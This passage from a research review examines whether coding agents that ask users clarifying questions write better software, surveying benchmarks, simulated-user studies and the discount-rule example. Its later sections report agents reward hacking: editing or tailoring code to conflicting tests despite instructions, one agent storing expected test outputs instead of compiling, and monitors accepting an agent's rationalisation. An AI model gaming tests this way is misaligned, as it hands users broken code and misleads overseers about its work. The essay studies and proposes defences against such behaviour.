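Agents also failed the tests for 6.1% to 7.8% of all requirements despite having described those requirements correctly. In one task, the program had to report an error if the historical data was malformed, but return empty results if the history was valid and had no entries. Luna explained this rule correctly, but its code converted the data to a list before checking it. An empty dictionary, which is the wrong kind of data, therefore became a valid empty list, and the program returned empty results instead of an error.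 Running the code on an empty dictionary would have exposed the mistake, but asking the client another question wouldn't have helped.

Code was still more likely to pass its tests when the agent understood the requirement. When an agent answered questions about a requirement correctly, its code passed the matching tests 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 34% to 68% when it answered incorrectly. Some code passed despite a wrong or incomplete answer, perhaps because the agent worked out the missing details while programming.

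### Does it help if the user stays available?

Li and colleagues also let the same two cheaper models alternate between asking and programming. Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. Both models also understood the requirements less well at the end. The researchers suspect that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with what the client told them later. An agent that can ask at any time may also put off questions it should ask before it starts. Stronger models might cope better, but the result is another reason to ask before programming.

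In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues tested agents on 75 tasks from existing benchmarks, which normally give the agent all the requirements at the start. Their simulated user instead begins with a brief description, inspects each version of the code, and adds or corrects requirements one at a time. They modelled this user on the terse, exacting developers who are common in *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents.

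| Model | All requirements at the start | Requirements revealed by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.7% |

The sessions with a user also cost 2 to 3.5 times as much for the models with known prices. The user's demanding personality explains only a small part of the drop. With a neutral user who gave the requirements when asked, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each solved 29.3%.

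Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify the problems in 287 failed sessions. Programming errors and forgotten requirements each made up about a third, and misunderstandings about 14%. In another 12%, the simulated user had never mentioned the requirement, so the agent wasn't to blame. By the end, the best agents had at least attempted more than 90% of what the user wanted, so they had most of the information, but they didn't turn it into correct code.

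The experiment compared agents that talked to the user with agents given a complete description, which many users can't provide. It didn't include agents given only the brief opening description, so it doesn't show that talking to the user makes software worse.

*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had agents rebuild 480 open-source projects from short, vague descriptions, which averaged about one twenty-fifth the length of the full specification. The agent could ask a simulated user up to 16 questions, at any point. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 38.2% of the test cases. No model built more than 13 projects that passed every case.

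Allowing more questions helped only up to a point. On 50 of the smaller projects, GLM-5.1 passed 22.9% of test cases with a limit of 8 questions, 37.4% with 16 and 34.4% with 24. With the highest limit, it recovered more of the missing requirements, but more of its questions also failed to match anything the simulated user knew.

Giving the agent runnable examples helped much more. The simulated user could already describe some example inputs and outputs if asked, but when Peng and colleagues put the same examples in the workspace as files the agent could run, GLM-5.1's pass rate rose from 37.4% to 61.8%. The model recovered slightly fewer requirements by asking, so the gain probably came from being able to check its code. This matches TiCoder's results on short functions.

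The fourth benchmark, *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), turns 109 of 11,260 recorded coding sessions with real users into repeatable tasks. A simulated user has the original user's later messages and sends each one only when it fits what the new agent has done. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 63% of the tasks and needed an average of 1.4 corrections, while MiniMax-2.7 passed 40% and needed 2.2. A mild hint counted as a fifth of a correction. Across seven models, those that passed more tasks needed fewer corrections. But every agent had the simulated user's help, so the results don't show how much that help improved the software.

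### How closely do simulated users resemble real ones?

The simulated client in SWE-Clar has made every decision before the agent asks its first question. Where a real client had changed a requirement, Li and colleagues kept only the final version. On average, 69% of the requirements that real clients added after their first request appeared in the first quarter of the conversation, and the other 31% came later. Some clients may have had these later requirements in mind from the start, but others may have thought of them only after seeing part of the work, in which case the agent could not have learned them by asking early.

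A second copy of Luna also checks the simulated client's replies. It sent back 561 of 4,418, and about 300 of those replies turned out to be wrong. So a model that had all the requirements gave a wrong first answer to at least one question in 15. The checking corrected most of these errors, but a real client's answers are not checked this way.

Even a few wrong answers could undo much of the gain. If a client gave wrong information about one requirement in 20, independently of the others, roughly 23% of tasks would contain a mistake, since each task has about five requirements. If every mistake caused a test to fail, Luna's pass rate would fall from 49% to about 38%.

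Simulated users also react differently from the people they imitate. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) compared simulated replies with what real users had written at the same point in 89 recorded sessions, using a language model to rate their similarity from 0 to 100. The simulated user from SWE-Together scored 51, the one from SWE-Interact scored 35, and the paper's own scored 53. When a new agent took a different path from the recorded one, the SWE-Together user often had no suitable message and accepted the work or told the agent to continue. This happened at least once in 96% of its sessions. In 70% of its sessions, the SWE-Interact user asked for work that the real user had never requested.

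Wu and colleagues had reported a more favourable result. They showed four people pairs of sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and asked which was real. The four picked the simulated one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Both findings can be true, because a reply like "looks good, continue" sounds human even when the real user would have objected.

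Which model plays the user can also change an agent's score. Opus 4.8 solved 22.7% of the SWE-Interact tasks when Opus 4.7 played the user and 30.7% when GPT-5.5 did. The difference is only six tasks, so chance may explain some of it. In ICAE-Bench, GLM-5.1's pass rate ranged from 27.4% to 40.7% across three models playing the user, even though all three drew their answers from the same stored records.

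The largest comparison with real people comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 problems, such as changing a flight, to the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, who tended to give all the details at once and stay polite when it made mistakes. But Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. Zhou and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to coding, so it is uncertain whether simulated users in the coding benchmarks make agents look better or worse than they would with real people.

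### What studies with people have measured

The closest evidence from real people still comes from Mu and colleagues' ClarifyGPT experiment. Answers from programmers who had seen the correct tests raised GPT-4's success rate by about 10 points.

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 did not measure how much asking first improves the software. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers worked with a coding agent on 33 real issues. They solved 16 (55%) of the 29 issues the researchers counted, but there was no comparison group whose agent couldn't ask questions. In *Curiosity by Design* (2025), computing students rated a coding assistant's questions but not the resulting code. Kim and colleagues had 16 users of coding agents read simulated replays of their own sessions with three different agents. Fourteen changed how they ranked the agents, but they didn't work with the agents themselves.

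In recorded sessions, people sometimes supply missing information only after the agent has gone wrong, and this doesn't always help. In one session from *SWE-chat*, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's corrections.

When an assistant asks questions first, people may also check its result less carefully. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions before making its recommendation. Everyone saw one recommendation that met all the stated requirements and two that each failed to meet one.

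| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The recommendations after questions matched people's stated preferences, so some of the extra acceptance was justified. But people also accepted more recommendations that broke a requirement. They missed such errors most often in the part of the decision that a question had covered. For example, someone might say they wanted to install the lock themselves and be recommended a model they could install but that would take two weeks to arrive, when they needed it within one. People accepted 60% of recommendations with this kind of error, compared with 43% when the error was in a part the assistant hadn't asked about.

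None of these people were judging software, and programmers can run tests instead of relying on reading. But if programmers react the same way, they will check least carefully where they have just answered a question. They could easily miss a mistake like Luna's, in which the agent understood the rule but wrote code that broke it.

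## Can clarification stop a coding agent from overfitting the tests?

Clarification helps most when the tests leave out something the user wants. It can also settle a conflict between a test and the request, if someone reports the conflict. If an agent already knows what the user wants but is rewarded only for passing the tests, the user's answer alone changes little.

Suppose a shop asks for a function that takes 10% off orders of $100 or more and 20% off orders of $200 or more. The agent can see three tests, for orders of $50, $100 and $200. It finds a formula that fits them all: from $100 up, divide the order total by ten and take off that percentage. A second model, which has read the request but not the agent's code, writes its own version. The two programs charge these prices:

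| Program | $50 | $100 | $200 | $150 | $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's formula | $50 | $90 | $160 | $127.50 | $0 |
| Separate version | $50 | $90 | $160 | $135 | $800 |

Both programs pass the three tests, but the agent's code charges nothing for a $1,000 order. The system runs the two programs on other totals, finds the distinguishing input $150, and asks the user what that order should cost. The user answers $135. The system adds this case to the tests, much as TiCoder keeps the tests its users approve, and the agent's code now fails. The system needs the user's answer because the separate version could have been the faulty one.

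### When the tests are too few

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much visible tests can overstate the quality of an agent's work. It used 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. Agents received a written specification and a set of visible tests that mostly checked one feature each. Hidden tests combined those features without adding requirements. The gap is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

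Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. In one database project, the agent wrote separate code for each type of command. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a second table. The largest gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 percentage points on tasks with a reference solution under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

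A user's answer gives the agent one more visible test, but extra visible tests don't always help. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, grew by 25 points on a C compiler task, and barely changed on several others. They suggest that extra tests help an agent that could write the right code but had no reason to, and can widen the gap when the code is too hard for it. The same probably applies to answers from a user.

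Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap *reward hacking*, which means earning the reward without doing the intended task, but they found few deliberate exploits. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't enough to show reward hacking, and it counts a solution as reward hacking only if a monitor inspects it and confirms that it cheats. A new example can correct an honest mistake, but an agent that is deliberately fitting the tests can fit the new example too.

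Even a large test suite can leave out a whole class of inputs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, and the compiler passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all the difference came from invalid programs, such as one that gives three arguments to a function with two parameters. A compiler should reject this program, but Claude's accepted it, and the standard suite had no invalid programs. Comparing Claude's compiler with GCC, an established compiler, on such programs would reveal the disagreement, and GCC's result could replace the user's answer. But comparing them only on valid programs would miss it, no matter how many were tried.

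### When a test contradicts the request

Suppose one of the shop's tests expects a $150 order to cost $140. No program can satisfy both this test and the written rule, which gives $135. The agent should report the conflict and ask which is right. The user might reply that the test has a typo, or that the request is out of date.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, studied what agents do in this situation. They started with 349 GitHub issues from SWE-bench and 103 hard competition problems, and made two impossible versions of each. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 changed the expected result of a single test. In the other, it kept the original test and added a second that contradicted it. For the GitHub issues, the researchers discarded any altered tests that the original fix or the unrepaired code could pass.

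Agents were told not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test conflicted with the specification. An agent that passed had therefore broken its instructions, for instance by editing a test or writing code tailored to it. GPT-5 passed 76% of the GitHub issues with one changed test and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the competition problems with one changed test.

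The wording of the instructions greatly affected pass rates on the competition problems. With contradictory tests and a looser prompt, GPT-5 and o3 both passed more than 85% of the time. With the strictest prompt, GPT-5 passed 1% of the time and o3 33%. On the GitHub issues, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's pass rate only from 66% to 54%.

Agents working on the GitHub issues had been told to stop but couldn't, because they had to complete a fixed number of turns. After each failed attempt, they received a list of failing tests. Zhong and colleagues then let agents end the run by submitting a set phrase that called for human intervention. On the issues with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate, initially 50%, fell much less. Success on ordinary tasks fell only slightly.

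This is good evidence that some agents will report a conflict if reporting it ends the task. It doesn't show what agents would do after getting an answer, because nobody replied to them and they didn't resume work.

An agent can also explain away a conflict between the task and the tests, which leaves it with nothing to ask about. In one GitHub issue, the task was to stop using outdated names for two database settings, but the altered test gave priority to an outdated name. Claude Opus 4.1 concluded that the test was meant to keep older projects working and wrote code to match it. Claude Opus 4, acting as a monitor, accepted this explanation. Across the GitHub issues, the monitoring models caught only 42% to 65% of the violations.

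Newer models still overfit conflicting or impossible tests. On a different set of impossible coding problems, Claude Mythos Preview exploited the tests in 37.5% of cases, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged it, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on the model. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, detected more cheating on its software tasks from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

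### Finding the conflict before the agent starts

A separate system can look for conflicts between the request and the tests, so the coding agent doesn't have to report them. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) uses three agents to do this. The first reads the request and the code, but not the tests, and writes an executable specification in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The second translates the tests into Lean without judging them. The third connects the two so that Lean can check whether the specification fails any of the tests.

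For example, one request is for years to appear with four digits. The specification turns year 1 into "0001", while the altered test requires "001". Lean can prove that any program that behaves like the specification will fail this test, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the specification matches the request. The researchers checked 60 of the proofs by hand and judged that 52 represented the task faithfully.

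Biyani and Dvijotham tested SpecGuard on the 349 GitHub issues from ImpossibleBench, using the version with one changed test. They compared it with a model that read the request and the tests and gave its own verdict, taking a majority of five votes. GPT-5.6 Sol ran both systems:

| | Conflicts found | Conflicts missed | No verdict | Sound tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard | 57.0% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
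| Majority of five model verdicts | 60.2% | 39.8% | 0% | 2.3% |

SpecGuard and the model's majority verdict found about the same number of conflicts. They differed mainly in that SpecGuard often gave no answer, while the majority verdict always gave one and reported no conflict in two-fifths of the tasks that had one. With Claude Fable 5, SpecGuard found more of the conflicts, 72.8%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it found nine of 22 real conflicts from recent GitHub projects, missed one and gave no answer on twelve.

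The cases without a verdict are good ones to ask the user about. In one, the request was about joining matrices together, while the altered test concerned multiplying them. The request didn't determine the right product, so SpecGuard was right to give no verdict. Asking the user about every reported conflict and every undecided case would cover about 92% of the conflicting tasks, but it would also interrupt the user on about 24% of the sound ones. SpecGuard doesn't ask users anything, so whether they would resolve these cases correctly remains untested.

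### When only passing counts

Zhao and colleagues also describe a case where more information about what the user wanted would have made little difference. An agent working on the C compiler task produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version stored the expected results of the visible tests instead of compiling anything, so it passed 97% of them and none of the hidden ones. The software directing the agent kept this version because it selected programs by their visible score.

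The agent had the full specification and had already written a compiler that partly followed it. If the system had asked the user about one more C program and shown the agent the answer, the agent could have stored that result too. If the system had selected versions by their score on the hidden tests, it would have kept the real compiler.

Some agents also consider how their code will be graded when they decide what to submit. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) catalogues how agents exploit the rewards for coding tasks. It lists specialising code to visible tests and reasoning about hidden tests as separate behaviours.

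Asking the agent to review its own work has had mixed results. In an earlier study, Zhao and colleagues had agents speed up code for graphics processors in 43 tasks. In 78.5% of runs, the code did better on the visible speed test but didn't speed up the training of a full model. When the agents had to check for this after each score improvement, the share fell to 59.1%. On ten algorithm problems, however, the same check raised the share of runs that overfit from 44.1% to 64.8%. The reviews left the scoring unchanged, so agents still gained from fitting the visible test.

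A user's answers can change what the agent gains from overfitting the tests if the system uses those answers to decide which program to accept. This works only if the questions cover the inputs where the code is wrong and the agent can't simply fit its code to the answers.

### Who chooses the questions?

An agent that chooses its own questions may leave out the ones that would reveal errors in its code. In the discount example, it could ask about orders of $40, $100 and $200, and the user's answers would all match its formula. The omission may be unintentional, because an agent that hasn't considered orders between $100 and $200 has no reason to ask about them.

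A separate system can generate the questions instead. Lahiri suggests aiming tests at the places where different models or agents would write different code from the same prompt. SpecGuard offers some evidence for using a separate system, since the agent that writes the specification can't see the tests and so can't copy their errors.

There is also evidence that a judge does better without seeing the code. The system in *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* takes its inputs from the written description and has a model judge the program's outputs against that description, with the code hidden. In one example, a program gave Bob as the winner of a coin game that Alice should have won. A model that read the code followed its logic and accepted the answer, while the model that saw only the result noticed the mistake. In tests with three open models, the method scored up to 39% higher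 on a standard measure of correct verdicts than having the same model read the code.

The code still influences the questions in that system, because it discards any input that crashes the program. If the discount function crashed on an order with a refund, the judge would never see that order. A system that asks the user could keep such inputs and ask whether they are valid.

Separate question writers can also be weak. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) found that coding agents struggle to write strong test suites from specifications. Two models may also share a misreading, as sampled programs often do. If both count the delivery charge towards the $100, they will agree on every order, so the system won't ask whether the charge counts.

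### Keeping some answers from the agent

Once the agent sees that a $150 order should cost $135, it can correct the rule or add an exception for $150, and either change passes the new test. Agents often make the narrower fix even when they aren't trying to exploit anything, as some did in the tasks that Liu and colleagues built. In those tasks, a simulated user described the visible consequences after each failed attempt, but even after four attempts the agents did worse than agents that had the full specification from the start.

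One safeguard is to hide some of the user's answers from the agent. If the user labels six orders, the system might show the agent three and use the other three to check its code. Code with an exception for $150 would then fail on a hidden $180 order, which the agent's formula prices at $147.60 instead of $162.

The results of ImpossibleBench support hiding tests in general. When agents couldn't see the tests, their pass rate on impossible GitHub issues fell to nearly zero, but they also solved fewer ordinary issues. Letting agents read the tests but not change them preserved more of their ordinary performance, though they could still write code tailored to the tests. These experiments used the benchmark's tests, and nobody has shown that hiding a handful of a user's answers would work as well. With only six answers, hiding any of them also leaves fewer to guide the agent.

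Hidden answers also become less useful if the agent can keep trying. Suppose a program guesses the answers to three hidden true-or-false questions. It has a one in eight chance of matching all three. If the agent submits ten such programs, each guessing independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or about 74%. Telling the agent only that it failed makes passing by guesswork slower but doesn't prevent it.

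The system could therefore look for a new distinguishing input and ask about it after every revision, though for coding agents this is still only a proposal. Jha's solver looked for one after each answer, but it built programs from a small library and could prove when no disagreement remained. With ordinary code, an agent could keep adding exceptions for individual orders, and the user would lose patience long before it had covered them all.

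The separate version could reduce the number of questions, because once the user has confirmed its results on several orders, the system could compare the agent's code with it on thousands more. For a function as small as the discount rule, delivering the separate version would be simpler. In a large project, it might be a slow or partial model of the behaviour that matters, useful for checking the agent's code but not for release.

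Biyani and Dvijotham tested a related idea by having a model write the intended behaviour as a Python program, then running the disputed tests against that program. This found 74.8% of the conflicts, but the task was easier than in the main comparison because the system received both the original and the altered tests. The experiment used the program to check faulty tests, so it doesn't show how well such a program would catch an agent's faulty code.

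### When the user approves a wrong output

People often get these answers wrong, and hiding the answers makes their mistakes harder to find. Suppose the system asks whether a $150 order should cost $127.50, and the user sees a plausible discount and says yes. If the system shows the agent the resulting test, the agent can point out that it contradicts the request. If the system hides the test, a correct program fails and the agent can't see why. It may then keep changing correct code until something passes. The user's mistake has created an impossible task like the ones Zhong and colleagues built on purpose.

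Asking the user for the price instead of proposing one would avoid suggesting a wrong answer, though the user could still miscalculate. The system could also check its hidden answers before it rejects any code. If the agent's program and the separate version both charge $135 and only the user's answer differs, the system could show the user both prices next to the written rule and ask again. Kapugama's method for finding suspicious labels works in a similar way, but nobody has yet tried it with real users and a coding agent.
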